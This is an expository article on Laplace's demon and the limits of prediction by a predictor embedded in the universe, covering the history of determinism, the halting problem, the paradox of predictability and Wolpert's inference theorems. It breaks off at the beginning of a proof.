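# Laplace's demon and the theorems that limit prediction from inside the universe

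## What did Laplace claim, and what would his demon need?

Laplace's demon is an imagined intellect that knows all the laws of nature and the complete present state of the universe, and calculates from them the entire past and future. The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace described it in 1814, calling it only "an intelligence"; later writers called it a demon. It became the standard picture of determinism, roughly the thesis that the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix the future. Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers, logicians and physicists have argued, and in some cases proved, that a predictor that is physically part of the universe cannot answer every question about that universe, even if the laws are deterministic and the predictor has unlimited computing power. It is less clear how much this matters outside specially built cases, or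 how much it would limit a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### The passage and its purpose

Laplace describes the demon near the start of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), a book for general readers that grew out of a lecture of 1795. He writes that we ought to regard the present state of the universe as the effect of its earlier state and the cause of the next one. He then imagines an intelligence that could grasp, at one instant, all the forces at work in nature and the situation of every being in it, and that was vast enough to analyze these data mathematically. A single formula would give it the movements of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes."

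Laplace used this passage to explain why a world without real chance still needs a theory of probability. In his view, humans come nearest to the intelligence in astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and announced its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and put its closest approach to the sun near the start of April 1759. The comet arrived within a few weeks of that date. Laplace adds that a molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference lies in our ignorance. But the human mind "will always remain infinitely removed" from the intelligence, which would have no such ignorance, so it has to work with probabilities.

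Laplace illustrates this with three urns, one holding only black balls and two holding only white. Someone who knows only this should assign a probability of one third to drawing a black ball from urn C. The probability rises to one half for someone who also knows that urn A holds white balls, and to one for someone who knows that A and B both do. The balls in urn C are the same in all three cases. The demon would assign every event a probability of 0 or 1.

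### Older versions, and a later one

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had the idea before Laplace. In 1702 he was defending his doctrine that mind and body run in step without acting on each other. Pierre Bayle had objected that a body could hardly find its way about without a mind to steer it. Leibniz replied that a man could build a machine that walks around a town and turns at the right corners, and that a more perfect mind could allow for far more obstacles. If the world were a finite number of atoms obeying mechanical laws, he argued, a finite mind could predict with certainty everything that would happen in a given period. But he thought the world was not finite in this way, so only God's infinite mind could foresee everything.

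In 1758, the Jesuit scientist Roger Joseph Boscovich imagined a mind that knows the law of forces and the position, velocity and direction of every point of matter at one instant. In his account, which Information Philosopher's *Laplace's Demon* reprints, such a mind could foresee all the motions that necessarily follow. It could even work out the law of forces from any continuous stretch of the motion, however short. Unlike Laplace, Boscovich set aside motions that come from free will. But he included velocities, which Laplace's sentence of 1814 leaves out, although nobody can calculate where a planet is going from its position alone.

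By then the idea was common in France. The Marquis de Condorcet published a version in 1768, and Baron d'Holbach wrote in 1770 that a geometer with full knowledge could show that each molecule in a whirlwind of dust moves exactly as it must. D'Holbach extended this to every thought and passion in a political revolution. Laplace gave his first version in a lecture in 1773. He described the intelligence and its grasp of past and future, but did not mention calculation.

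In his 1872 lecture, *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond used the demon to mark a limit of science. He restated Laplace's formula as one infinite system of simultaneous differential equations, giving the place, direction and velocity of every atom at every instant. He then argued that even a mind with this formula would not understand what matter and force are, or how moving atoms come to feel anything. If it put together all the atoms that made up Caesar at the Rubicon, each in its place and with its proper velocity, Caesar would stand there again with the same ambitions and memories. The mind would still not understand why this arrangement of atoms has sensations. Du Bois-Reymond concluded "ignorabimus", or "we will not know". This is a limit on explanation rather than prediction, since he never doubted that such a mind could calculate every movement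 of Caesar's body.

### Did Laplace get determinism from mechanics?

Modern textbooks derive determinism from the equation m·d²x/dt² = F(x), where m is a body's mass, x its position and F the force on it. The equation has exactly one solution for a given starting position and velocity. Van Strien (2014) argues in *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics* that Laplace could not have proved this, though readers usually suppose he had it in mind. The proof needs a theorem on when differential equations have unique solutions, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy did the first work on that only in the 1820s. In 1876 Rudolf Lipschitz gave a more exact condition, that some constant K must satisfy |F(x₁) − F(x₂)| ≤ K·|x₁ − x₂| for any two positions x₁ and x₂. The force therefore may not change infinitely steeply from one place to the next.

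Where a force breaks this condition, the laws of motion can allow a body more than one future. Siméon Denis Poisson, once Laplace's student, discussed such cases in 1806. For example, a body of unit mass may start at rest at x = 0, with a force √x that pushes it outward. The force is zero at x = 0, so the body can stay there forever. But it can also stay until any time T and then move along x = (t − T)⁴/144. The acceleration along that path is (t − T)²/12, which equals √x, so the equation of motion holds at every moment. Poisson held that the correct solution was for the body to stay put, since no force acts on it. That may be sensible, but it is an extra assumption that does not follow from the equation.

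Just before he introduces the intelligence, Laplace appeals to the principle of sufficient reason: nothing happens without a cause that produces it. Van Strien completes the argument with the "law of continuity" that eighteenth-century writers took from Leibniz, according to which nature makes no jumps. If the world could jump from one state to another, nothing in the first state would determine which state came next. So each state must develop from the one before by infinitely small steps, and in that sense be caused by it.

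The negative half of this case rests on the dates of theorems and is hard to dispute. The positive half is partly a reconstruction, because Laplace explicitly names sufficient reason, but the step through continuity comes from Condorcet and from the *Encyclopédie* of Diderot and d'Alembert. Either way, Laplace assumed determinism and did not prove it. The physics of the next hundred years did not justify the assumption either. *Was physics ever deterministic?* (van Strien 2021) found that deterministic equations for all phenomena remained far out of reach during that period.

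### Laws, state and calculation

If s is the complete state of the universe now, including velocities, and the laws give a rule φₜ that turns the state at one moment into the state a time t later, then the future state is φₜ(s). To know it, the demon needs three things: the rule, the state s, and the ability to compute φₜ(s). Having two of these does not guarantee the third. Laplace had the law of gravity and good observations of the solar system, but he still wrote in 1772 that the equations for the heavenly bodies left no hope of an exact solution, so he used approximations.

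Twentieth-century physics cast doubt on the rule. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, the laws give only probabilities for measurement results, although other readings, such as the many-worlds and de Broglie–Bohm interpretations, restore determinism. Classical physics has a gap too. In 2003 the philosopher John Norton described a dome shaped so that a ball at rest on its top obeys the √x equation above, and the laws allow the ball to stay there forever or roll off at any moment. Werndl argues in *Determinism and Indeterminism* that whether such cases make Newtonian physics indeterministic depends on what one counts as Newtonian mechanics.

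That case against the demon depends on which physics turns out to be right, but the theorems about prediction from inside the universe do not. They show that there are questions the predictor must get wrong even if the laws are deterministic, and often even if it has perfect data and unlimited computing power.

### Determinism without predictability

This requires a precise definition of determinism, which *Strong Determinism* (Chen 2022) provides. A theory is deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey its laws and agree at one time agree at all times. Norton's dome fails this test because two worlds can match until time T and then differ, with the ball still on top in one and rolling in the other. The definition compares whole histories and does not refer to what anyone knows or can calculate.

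A process is predictable for a given predictor if that predictor, with what it can find out and compute, can reach the true answer before the event. Van Kampen (1991), in *Determinism and predictability*, holds that determinism in Laplace's sense can be neither verified nor falsified, while predictability is a matter of degree and varies between phenomena. Chaotic systems are the familiar example of deterministic processes that are hard to predict, because tiny differences at the start grow quickly. According to van Strien, Laplace distinguished only between what one can predict in principle and what one can predict in practice, not between determinism and predictability.

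Laplace also did not say whether his intelligence is inside or outside the universe. An external predictor's predictions are not events in the universe, so nothing inside can read or react to them. If the universe is deterministic, an external predictor that knows its laws and state and can do the calculations could be right about everything without contradiction.

An embedded predictor is a physical part of the universe that it predicts. Its memory is made of matter and its calculations take time. Its forecasts are also physical events, so they are part of the future it has to foresee, and other things can respond to them. The mind Leibniz imagined is closer to this than Laplace's, because it could use its foresight to build a ship that finds its own way to port, while Laplace's only contemplates. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even classical physics limits such a predictor. The philosopher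 Jenann Ismael went further in a 2024 talk, *Laplace Meets Gödel*, arguing that there could never be a Laplacian demon in the world, whatever the physical theory.

### The halting problem and the diagonal argument

The clearest example of a deterministic process that cannot always be predicted comes from the theory of computation. *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon (Part I)* (Longley, 2006) also uses this theory to make determinism precise. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described what people now call a Turing machine. It has a tape of squares, as long as it needs, and a head that reads one square at a time. A finite table of rules fixes, for each symbol and each internal condition of the machine, what the head writes, which way it moves and which condition comes next. Given enough time, a Turing machine can calculate anything that an ordinary computer can. Nothing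 in it happens by chance, so anyone who has the program and its input has the laws and the complete state, and only has to do the calculation.

The halting problem is the task of telling, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program does not solve the problem, because a program that has not stopped after a billion steps may stop at the next one.

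No program can do this task for all cases. The proof relies on the fact that a program is text, so a program can take another program's text, or even its own, as input.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a program H that does the task. It takes the text of any program P and any input, always finishes, and prints "halts" or "runs for ever", and is always correct.
2. Use H as a component of a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D first has H work out what P does with its own text as input. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops.
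3. Now run D on the text of D. If H prints "halts" for this case, D loops for ever. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops.
4. H is wrong both times. But H was supposed to be always correct, so there is no such program.

A better program might classify D correctly, but the same construction applied to that program would produce a new one that it fails to classify correctly. The proof still allows H to be right about every program that anyone cares about, and about most others.

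Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. If all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, H's verdicts can be arranged in a table, where row i, column j holds the verdict on program i when its input is the text of program j. The entries where i equals j form the diagonal. Given the text of program i, D does the opposite of the verdict in row i, column i. D is also a program, so it has a number, k. The entry in row k, column k is H's verdict on D when D is given its own text, and D does the opposite, so the verdict is wrong. Georg Cantor used the same method in 1891 to show that no numbered list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Changing the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on produces a sequence that differs from every one on the list.

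The halting proof depends on two conditions, one of which is unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input can be in only 2ⁿ different states, so within that many steps it must either stop or repeat a state. A larger machine can in principle find out which by simulating it for that long. In practice this would take too long even for small n, since 2³⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

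The other condition is that D can obtain H's verdict on D, which it does by containing a copy of H. If the verdicts came from an oracle, meaning something that no Turing machine could imitate, no Turing machine could contain a copy of it, and the oracle could be right about every Turing machine. It would be outside the programs it predicts, as an external predictor is outside the universe. An embedded predictor lacks this protection, because a machine in the same world may receive the forecast of its own behaviour and do the opposite.

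## Can a predictor foretell what a machine will do if the machine is told the prediction?

No predictor can correctly tell a machine what it will do if the machine always does the opposite of what is predicted, however much the predictor knows and however fast it calculates. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Few dispute the result, but they disagree about what makes the prediction impossible and whether this has any bearing on free will or determinism.

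### A box with two lights

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. She calls this a counterpredictive device. Newton's laws allow someone to build one on a tabletop. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, describes an equivalent program of a few lines. It prompts the user to predict whether it will choose "true" or "false", reads the reply and chooses the other. Anyone who reads the code can fully understand how the program behaves.

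Suppose the universe is deterministic and a Laplacean predictor has to enter its prediction into the box. Whichever light it predicts, its entry will cause the box to flash the other one. This happens even if the predictor can do the calculation and has both the laws and the earlier state of the universe, which together fix which light will flash. More data or computing power would not help, because the prediction goes into the box before the box acts, and according to Ismael, the causal order is the one that matters.

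Ismael compares the case to time travel. The philosopher John Earman described a rocket that fires a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch turns on only if the rocket detects the returning probe. The rocket seems to fire if and only if it does not fire. Such stories have consistent versions, but each requires something to go wrong, such as the sensor failing or a traveller who wants to kill his grandfather slipping on a banana peel. The starting conditions of the universe must then be exactly right to produce that accident. That may be acceptable in a universe with time loops, but it would be surprising in an ordinary deterministic one, where the laws put no such restriction on how things start. She concludes that the mistake is to suppose that a predictor inside the universe could have the complete state, since influences that have not yet reached the predictor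 can still reach the machine.

### An equation without a solution

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the case to a single equation. They allow the predictor perfect data and as much computing power as it likes, so that ignorance cannot be the reason for its failure. At time t₁ the predictor prints P, which is either 0 or 1, on a slip of paper. At a later time t₂ the device performs an action A, which is also either 0 or 1. The predictor's task is

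P = A.

They then add two conditions. The device receives P before it acts, and whenever it receives P, it does the opposite:

A = not-P.

Together these require

P = not-P,

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this. If not-P is written as 1 − P, the only solution is P = ½, which is not one of the permitted answers.

The argument needs both conditions. A predictor that hides its prediction until the device has acted can be right. For this reason, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the paradox little weight in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). The predictor could seal its prediction in an envelope, or encrypt it and hand over the key afterwards.

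Several earlier writers thought that the outcome depended on whether the predictor or the device could calculate faster. The predictor might calculate that the device will answer 0 with 1, and secretly change its prediction to 1. The device would answer that with 0, so the predictor would change its prediction again, and so on until time ran out. Rummens and Cuypers prevent this race by fixing t₁ in advance. The predictor can revise its prediction any number of times before t₁, but then it has to print one, and the device still has time to react. If the predictor could delay until just before t₂, it might be right, but only because the device would have too little time to respond, which would hardly count as a prediction.

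If the equation has no solution, the predictor finds no correct answer, but it still does something. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that it prints 0 by default. The device then does 1. The initial state and the laws still fix both events, and any onlooker who knows how the two machines work can predict them. The predictor can also work out that its slip will show 0, that the device will do 1, and that its output will therefore be false. But it cannot correct the slip, because if it printed 1, the device would do 0.

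The predictor in this case has all the knowledge it needs. It fails only to put the right answer where the device will read it, so calling the device "unpredictable" makes the failure sound much larger than it is.

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between embedded and external predictors by counting equations. Let U₀ be the state of the universe at the start. The laws fix the slip and the action as functions of that state:

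P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀).

An external predictor makes a prediction P*, which is not an event in the universe, and succeeds if P* = A. This gives three equations in three unknowns (P, A and P*), which always have a solution. In the default case, the solution is P* = 1. An embedded predictor succeeds if P = A, which adds a third equation but no third unknown. The laws have already fixed both P and A, which need not be equal.

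Prediction is hardest when the machine's action depends on the prediction, so that A = f(P) for some rule f. A correct prediction must then satisfy P = f(P). If the machine always does what is predicted, any prediction will be correct. With two possible actions, a machine can react to a prediction in only four ways: always do 0, always do 1, do what is predicted, or do the opposite. Only the last leaves the predictor without a correct answer, so Rummens and Cuypers' view that solvable cases are exceptions is doubtful.

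In many other cases the reaction is too small to matter. An astronomer calculating Jupiter's position can ignore the computer's gravitational pull on the planet. But Rummens and Cuypers point out that a predictor is never completely independent of what it predicts. Complete independence would require what Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", which would let information out of the predicted system but no disturbance in, and no physical object can provide that.

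### Popper, MacKay, and Landsberg and Evans

Popper began the modern debate in 1950 with a two-part paper, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*. He gave three arguments that a physical predictor cannot completely predict its own future. Two concern the predictor's capacity. It cannot fully describe its own act of describing, and it cannot contain enough information about itself to predict accurately. Rummens and Cuypers set these two arguments aside because they already assume their predictor has unlimited capacity.

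Popper's remaining argument used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931. Any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, leaves some questions undecided, including whether the system itself is consistent. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether, at some later time, it would be able to say whether the information it then held was consistent. Gödel's theorem implies that the computer could not settle the question of consistency. Popper argued that it therefore could not predict whether it would be able to answer that question, even though the prediction concerns the future behaviour of a physical machine.

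Rummens and Cuypers reply that the computer need not be built to attempt such questions. A better one would print an error message whenever it met a purely mathematical problem, and that message is a physical event the computer could easily predict. This objection seems right, because Laplace's demon has to foresee what happens in the universe, not settle every question in mathematics. A box that reads a prediction and defies it is a harder problem, because a predictor that refuses to answer still hasn't made a correct prediction.

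Popper concluded from his arguments that determinism is false even in classical physics. Agassi (2022) explains in *Versions of Determinism* why this does not follow. Popper admitted that nobody could refute the bare claim that the past fixes the future, so he replaced it with a stronger claim, that every event is predictable in principle from within the universe, and refuted that. But refuting the stronger claim does not refute the weaker one. Agassi, who had studied with Popper, adds that there may be other ways to strengthen determinism into a testable theory, and Popper's argument would not apply to those theories.

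The British brain researcher Donald MacKay asked in 1960 whether a person would be bound to accept a prediction of what they will choose. He was willing to suppose that the brain works as mechanically as a clock. In a 1967 lecture he imagined a computer that can read all the relevant facts about someone's brain without disturbing it, and can calculate what that person will choose. An onlooker who sees the prediction has every reason to believe it. But if the person sees and believes it, their brain is no longer in the state the computer used in its calculation. The computer might allow for this by looking for a prediction that will come true if the person believes it. But that prediction may be false if the person does not believe it, so they would make no mistake by rejecting it.

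MacKay therefore counted a prediction of a choice as true only if it would hold whether or not the chooser heard or believed it. According to Rummens and Cuypers, he meant this to imply that statements about future human actions are neither true nor false until the person chooses. He hoped this would make room for free choice in a mechanical universe.

The physicist Peter Landsberg and D. A. Evans replied to MacKay in 1970. They constructed a prediction that defeats itself by changing the brain state of the person it concerns, and expressed the difficulty in an equation of the same kind as P = f(P). They also noted that one could easily program a computer to output 1 when given 0 and 0 when given 1, so the difficulty is not specific to minds. In a second paper, in 1972, they attacked MacKay's idea of truth, which requires that a future event not depend on things that help to cause it. No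 ordinary forecast could meet that standard if the forecast itself was one of the causes. Syrakos regards their 1970 paper as the clearest analysis of the paradox so far, and complains that few people have noticed it.

Their criticism leaves part of MacKay's point intact. A woman who is told that she will order tea is free to order coffee, and she makes no error of fact by doing so. But a colleague who wrote down "she will hear 'tea' and order coffee" was right, and that prediction was true before she chose.

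MacKay's argument also assumes that hearing the prediction affects the choice, but often it does not. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) discusses "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they already have strong reason to do. It uses these cases to argue against the idea, which goes back to Kant, that predicting and deciding belong to different standpoints that nobody can properly combine. In a happy case, a person can believe the prediction, decide to act on the same reasons, and turn out to be right.

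### Is the prediction's physical nature to blame?

Rummens and Cuypers think the paradox arises because an embedded predictor's output is a physical event, and so one of the causes of the future. Syrakos mostly agrees, but one of his examples shows that "outside the universe" needs a careful reading. His miniature universe is a row of five dominoes, and a push topples the first. Near the last domino are two slots and a heavy block that fits into either. In one slot the block props the last domino up, and in the other it lets the domino fall. A demon who is not part of this universe must predict what the last domino will do and announce the answer by placing the block. The slot that props the domino up stands for "it will fall", and the other slot stands for "it will stand".

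Although the demon is outside the system and knows everything about it, its prediction is bound to be wrong, because the answer becomes part of the system when the machine is told it. An external predictor avoids this problem only if its prediction has no effect on what it predicts, and Rummens and Cuypers define "external predictor" that way.

Syrakos next puts the demon inside. A computer sits in a sealed room with the dominoes and controls a mechanical arm that can move the block. It simulates everything in the room, including itself. He follows the simulation to find out exactly where it fails:

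1. The computer simulates the room moment by moment until it reaches the point at which the arm will move. To know which way the arm will go, it needs the final prediction, and it has not got that far yet.
2. It can assume for the time being that the domino will fall, and continue. The simulated arm then props the domino up, and the simulation ends with the domino standing. If the computer starts again from "it will stand", the domino falls. The two answers alternate for ever.
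3. It can try to solve for all moments at once. But the laws allow only two outcomes, a domino that stands because the block supports it and a domino that falls because the block does not. The rule for announcing predictions demands one of the other two combinations, so there is no solution to find.

Syrakos sensibly concludes that the instruction is impossible to carry out, just as it is impossible to fill in a square and also leave it empty. The laws are definite throughout, and they are why the computer cannot succeed.

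### Is it the halting problem again?

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers gives a different explanation, which *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2025) summarises and adopts. He argues that a predictor gains nothing by being outside the universe, because it still needs a procedure to get from the initial state and the laws to its answer. If a machine inside the universe can carry out the same procedure, it can work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite, even if nobody tells it the prediction. Gijsbers compares this to Turing's proof, in which the program D contains a copy of H and does the opposite of H's answer. He concludes that perfect knowledge of deterministic laws does not make everything predictable, whether or not the predictor is physical. According to Takács, Rummens replied in 2024 that this kind of unpredictability is an artificial piece of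 mathematics with no bearing on physical agents such as people.

Both arguments include a step in which an answer would have to equal its own opposite, but that step does not depend on the theory of computation. *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* makes this point about some related theorems on prediction, which rest on the fact that no yes-or-no answer is its own negation and do not require the predictors to be Turing machines. Ismael's box only has to choose the option that was not predicted, so it would defeat even a predictor whose methods no Turing machine could imitate, as long as that predictor had to enter its answer.

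Syrakos objects more directly that the halting problem is about whether something will ever happen, with no time limit. One can find out what a program will be doing after a trillion steps by running it that long. The paradox of predictability concerns a single event at a known time, such as which light is on at noon.

This matters for Gijsbers's claim about external predictors. If a universe develops in computable steps, an external predictor can simulate it step by step until noon. To defy this predictor, a machine inside the universe would have to run the same simulation and finish before noon. But the simulation includes the machine's own work on the simulation, so the machine falls behind and reaches noon without a result. The external predictor's simulation includes this failure, so the predictor correctly reports which light is on. *Free Agency and Determinism* describes a similar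 contrast in the work of the physicist Seth Lloyd, who treated people making decisions as Turing machines. No program can predict what all such machines will decide if they have unlimited time, but a program can if they have a time limit.

Gijsbers is right that there are questions about deterministic systems that no computable method can answer in every case, whether the predictor is inside or outside the system. But those questions are about whether something ever happens, with no time limit. For an event at a fixed time, it still matters whether the prediction can affect the event.

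### Does the impossibility need an explanation?

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the paradox needs no further diagnosis. Suppose someone tells you that he correctly predicts you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow, and that hearing this will make you choose not to have them. What he says is incoherent, and we can see this without a theory of physics. Similarly, it cannot be true that the predictor is right, that the box receives the prediction and that the box works properly. Any two of these can be true together, so a perfect predictor is possible as long as no working box receives its prediction. They add that the paradox does not need determinism, because a being that calculated nothing and received its information from the future would fail for the same reason.

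Dorst (2022), in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the encounter between predictor and machine is logically impossible, but still wants to know why. Similarly, mathematicians who have proved a theorem often look for another proof that explains why it is true. In the puzzle of the unstoppable force and the immovable object, learning that there is no greatest possible force is more instructive than learning only that the two cannot both exist.

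Ismael's 2019 answer, that an embedded predictor can never know the complete state of the universe, does not satisfy him. A predictor could guess the state without knowing it. If by luck it had exactly the right state and the right laws, its calculation should give the right light. Something must prevent this whenever a box is waiting for the prediction, and a limit on knowledge does not explain what.

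Dorst takes his answer from Ismael's 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free*, although she has since moved to a different one. Many philosophers think that the laws of nature govern events, so that the laws exist now and force the future to go one way. On the rival view, called Humean after David Hume, laws are only the best summary of everything that ever happens, past and future. The flash of the box is one of the facts that the laws summarise. If the box proves wrong a forecast based on a supposed law, that law was never part of the true summary. Dorst compares this to guessing which melody someone is playing on a piano when the only way to state the guess is to play a note on the same piano, which can make the guess wrong because the note becomes part of the melody.

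If laws govern, he argues, the situation is more like finding a stone tablet on which God has written, in plain English, everything that will happen. You read that the light will be red and enter "red", but the box flashes green. You must then have misread the tablet, no matter how often you checked it, and nothing explains the mistake.

Dorst accepts that this solution works only if there are no facts yet about the future when the predictor makes its forecast, since otherwise the true summary already exists and the predictor might guess it. He therefore needs a view such as presentism, according to which only the present is real. He admits that presentism seems to conflict with some of the best physical theories, and that hardly anyone has worked out how to combine it with the Humean view of laws.

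The default case suggests a simpler explanation. The predictor that prints 0 can be completely right about the laws and the state of the universe, but it cannot complete a calculation that includes its own report as a step and then report the result truthfully to the box. This is hard to see in Dorst's example because the answer is already written on the tablet. A predictor has to calculate the answer from the laws, and this calculation needs its own result before it can finish.

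The same reply fits his example of two colleagues, Avi and Trey. Avi has guessed the laws and the complete state of the universe at some past time. Trey plans to calculate from her guess what a counterpredictive device will do, and to enter the result into the device. Dorst argues that Avi should lose confidence in her guess as soon as she hears of the plan, because if Trey calculates correctly, the device will prove the guess wrong, however she changes it. But if her guess is right, Trey's calculation has to cover his own calculating and the result he will enter, so it gets stuck where Syrakos's computer does. Avi can keep her guess and doubt that Trey will ever finish. This holds whether laws govern events or only summarise them, so the paradox gives little support to either view.

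### Free will and determinism

MacKay hoped the paradox would help reconcile free will with a mechanical brain. Syrakos would like people to have free will that physical laws do not determine, but he denies that the paradox supports any view about free will, partly because a box of lamps can also make predictions fail and nobody thinks it has a will. He also points out that a signal counts as a prediction only by convention. Pressing the green button means "green" because people have agreed that it does. If they agreed that the green button means "red" and the red button means "green", the same box would make every prediction come true without being rewired.

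Swapping the labels would not trick a person who knew the new code, because the person would respond to what the signal means. Syrakos takes this as a sign that reasons rather than physical causes drive human behaviour, though he concedes that the paradox does not prove it. A machine that looked up the code before it answered would be equally hard to trick. In a signed review of Syrakos's paper, the physicist Julio Gea-Banacloche found it hard to believe that professional philosophers still thought the paradox relevant to free will.

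Rummens and Cuypers also reject a direct link between unpredictability and freedom. A defiant machine shows that being unpredictable is not enough to make something free. Unpredictability is not necessary for freedom either. If a neighbour predicts that you will help to mend the shed, and you see no good reason not to, you lose no freedom by helping. They suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear. Someone who discovers that the predictor is trying to manipulate her may do the opposite, but in other circumstances she may go along with the prediction. A deterministic mechanism can produce this control, however, and whether it amounts to free will depends on a further theory, which they leave for another occasion.

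Takács draws the boldest conclusion, that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself. In her version, a superintelligent predictor called SIP9000 must press a blue or a red button at 11:59 to predict which bulb will be lit at noon, and a small circuit, the "Negator", lights the other bulb. She assumes that the predictor is right about every event and derives a contradiction from this one. The derivation is valid, but she defines scientific determinism as the thesis that a predictor could calculate every event in advance, and her predictor is part of the physical system it predicts. She has therefore refuted the claim that an embedded predictor could foretell everything, including its effect on machines built to falsify its predictions. Popper attacked the same claim, and Agassi's objection to him also applies to her.

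She has two reasons for defining determinism so strongly. First, Popper had argued that Heisenberg's case against determinism already assumed that determinism implies predictability from within. Second, she considers the weaker thesis trivial, because in a universe that never repeats itself one can always find a rule that connects each event with what followed it. Rummens and Cuypers avoid the second problem by requiring the rule to be law-like, although they don't say exactly what that means.

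Takács also tries to show that no physical agent can predict its own decisions, even if it isn't built to defy predictions. Her example is a man called Peter, whose brain works like a computer and who reads a correct prediction of his next decision on a screen. Reading it changes the state of his brain, so the prediction now rests on outdated information, and a new prediction would change his brain again. But his decision need not change when his brain does. If Peter has strong reasons to take the job he has been offered, he may read that he will take it and then take it. Her argument shows that a prediction can become obsolete once the agent learns of it, but not that every prediction must.

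Determinism in the ordinary sense is compatible with these results, because it does not require that anyone can predict anything. If SIP9000 presses the blue button by default, then in every world that starts in the same state, it presses blue at 11:59 and the red bulb lights at noon. An external predictor whose forecast never reaches the circuit predicts both events correctly.

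## What exactly do Wolpert's theorems prove?

A predictor fails against the box with two lights only because it has to enter its forecast into the box. David Wolpert, a computer scientist who trained as a physicist, proved that even if nothing receives its forecasts and works against them, every predictor inside the universe has some yes-or-no fact that it cannot be sure of getting right, because the fact concerns its own answer. He also proved that two predictors cannot both be sure of predicting each other if each can take on any question regardless of what the other is working on.

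Wolpert gave the full proofs in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and a simpler presentation in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). He treats prediction, observation, memory and control as forms of one activity, in which someone or something takes a question about the universe and then gives an answer.

### Histories, setups and conclusions

Wolpert starts from a set U of possible histories. Each member u is one complete history of the universe, across all of space and time, that the laws of physics allow. Suppose a forecaster considers a question about the weather at nine in the morning and gives her answer at eleven. She and her computer are part of the universe, so the history u includes everything they do. Three functions pick out the parts that matter:

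- X(u), the setup function, gives the question she considers at nine, together with the state of any computer or instrument she will use.
- Y(u), the conclusion function, gives her answer at eleven, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".
- Γ(u), the target, gives the quantity she wants to know, such as the state of the sky at noon.

Wolpert defines an inference device as the pair (X, Y), without reference to its memory, speed or method. His only condition is that Y takes each of its two values somewhere in U.

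Since a device can only say yes or no, a quantity with many values requires many questions, one for each value γ: "Is Γ equal to γ?" The correct answer in history u is

δ_γ(Γ(u)) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and −1 otherwise.

The device weakly infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, it has some setup x such that

Y(u) = δ_γ(Γ(u)) for every history u in which X(u) = x.

Whichever value of Γ someone asks about, there is a way to set up the device that guarantees a correct answer in every history with that setup. Γ must have at least two possible values, since otherwise there is nothing to find out.

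The definition does not specify the order of events, so it covers both observation and memory. An observer takes on a question before the event and answers after it, while someone who remembers takes on the question once the event is over.

Wolpert requires a knower to be able to answer questions because the usual logic of knowledge does not. In that logic, one can define things so that a stone on the moon "knows" whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on whether it is. On Wolpert's account, the stone knows nothing about sunlight because it cannot answer questions about it.

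### A universe with three histories

Wolpert's smallest example has only three histories.

| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Target Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 (yes) | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 (no) | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 (no) | 2 |

Γ has two possible values, so there are two questions to check.

With setup 1, the device correctly answers the question "Is Γ equal to 1?" in both histories where that setup occurs, a and c. In a, Γ is 1 and the device outputs yes. In c, Γ is 2 and it outputs no.

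Setup 1 fails for the question "Is Γ equal to 2?" because in history a the device outputs yes although Γ is 1. Setup 2 works because it occurs only in history b, where Γ is 1 and the device correctly outputs no.

The device therefore weakly infers Γ, but it succeeds in two different ways. Setup 1 leaves the value of Γ open, and the device's answer varies with it. Setup 2 leaves only one history, in which Γ is 1, so "No" is correct however the device arrived at it. Similarly, a forecaster who could ask "Will it rain?" only on days that were certain to be dry would always be right to answer "No".

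A device can weakly infer something by predicting it, by controlling it, or by accident. In an appendix to the 2007 paper, Wolpert lists other ways the definition is lenient. The device needs no information about which question it is answering. If a scientist misreads a display and a fault in the instrument happens to cancel the mistake, the answer still counts. A device may also be able to answer "Is it red?" and "Is it blue?" but not "Is it red or blue?"

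This leniency makes the impossibility results stronger. A device that can reliably predict Γ can answer each of the questions about it, and so weakly infers it. If a device cannot weakly infer Γ, then it cannot reliably predict Γ under any stricter definition. The leniency weakens results about what devices can do, because a device may pass the test without any foresight.

Neither setup guarantees a correct answer to another question in the table, "Is the history b?" With setup 1, the device's answer is yes in history a, which is wrong. With setup 2, its answer is no in history b, which is also wrong. Because b is the only history with setup 2, this means the device cannot infer its own setup. Other devices may be able to infer their setups, but no device can infer its own conclusion.

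### The question the demon cannot answer

Wolpert's first demon theorem is that for every device, there is some function it does not weakly infer. The proof takes any device and uses the device's own conclusion as the target, so that Γ = Y. There are again two questions.

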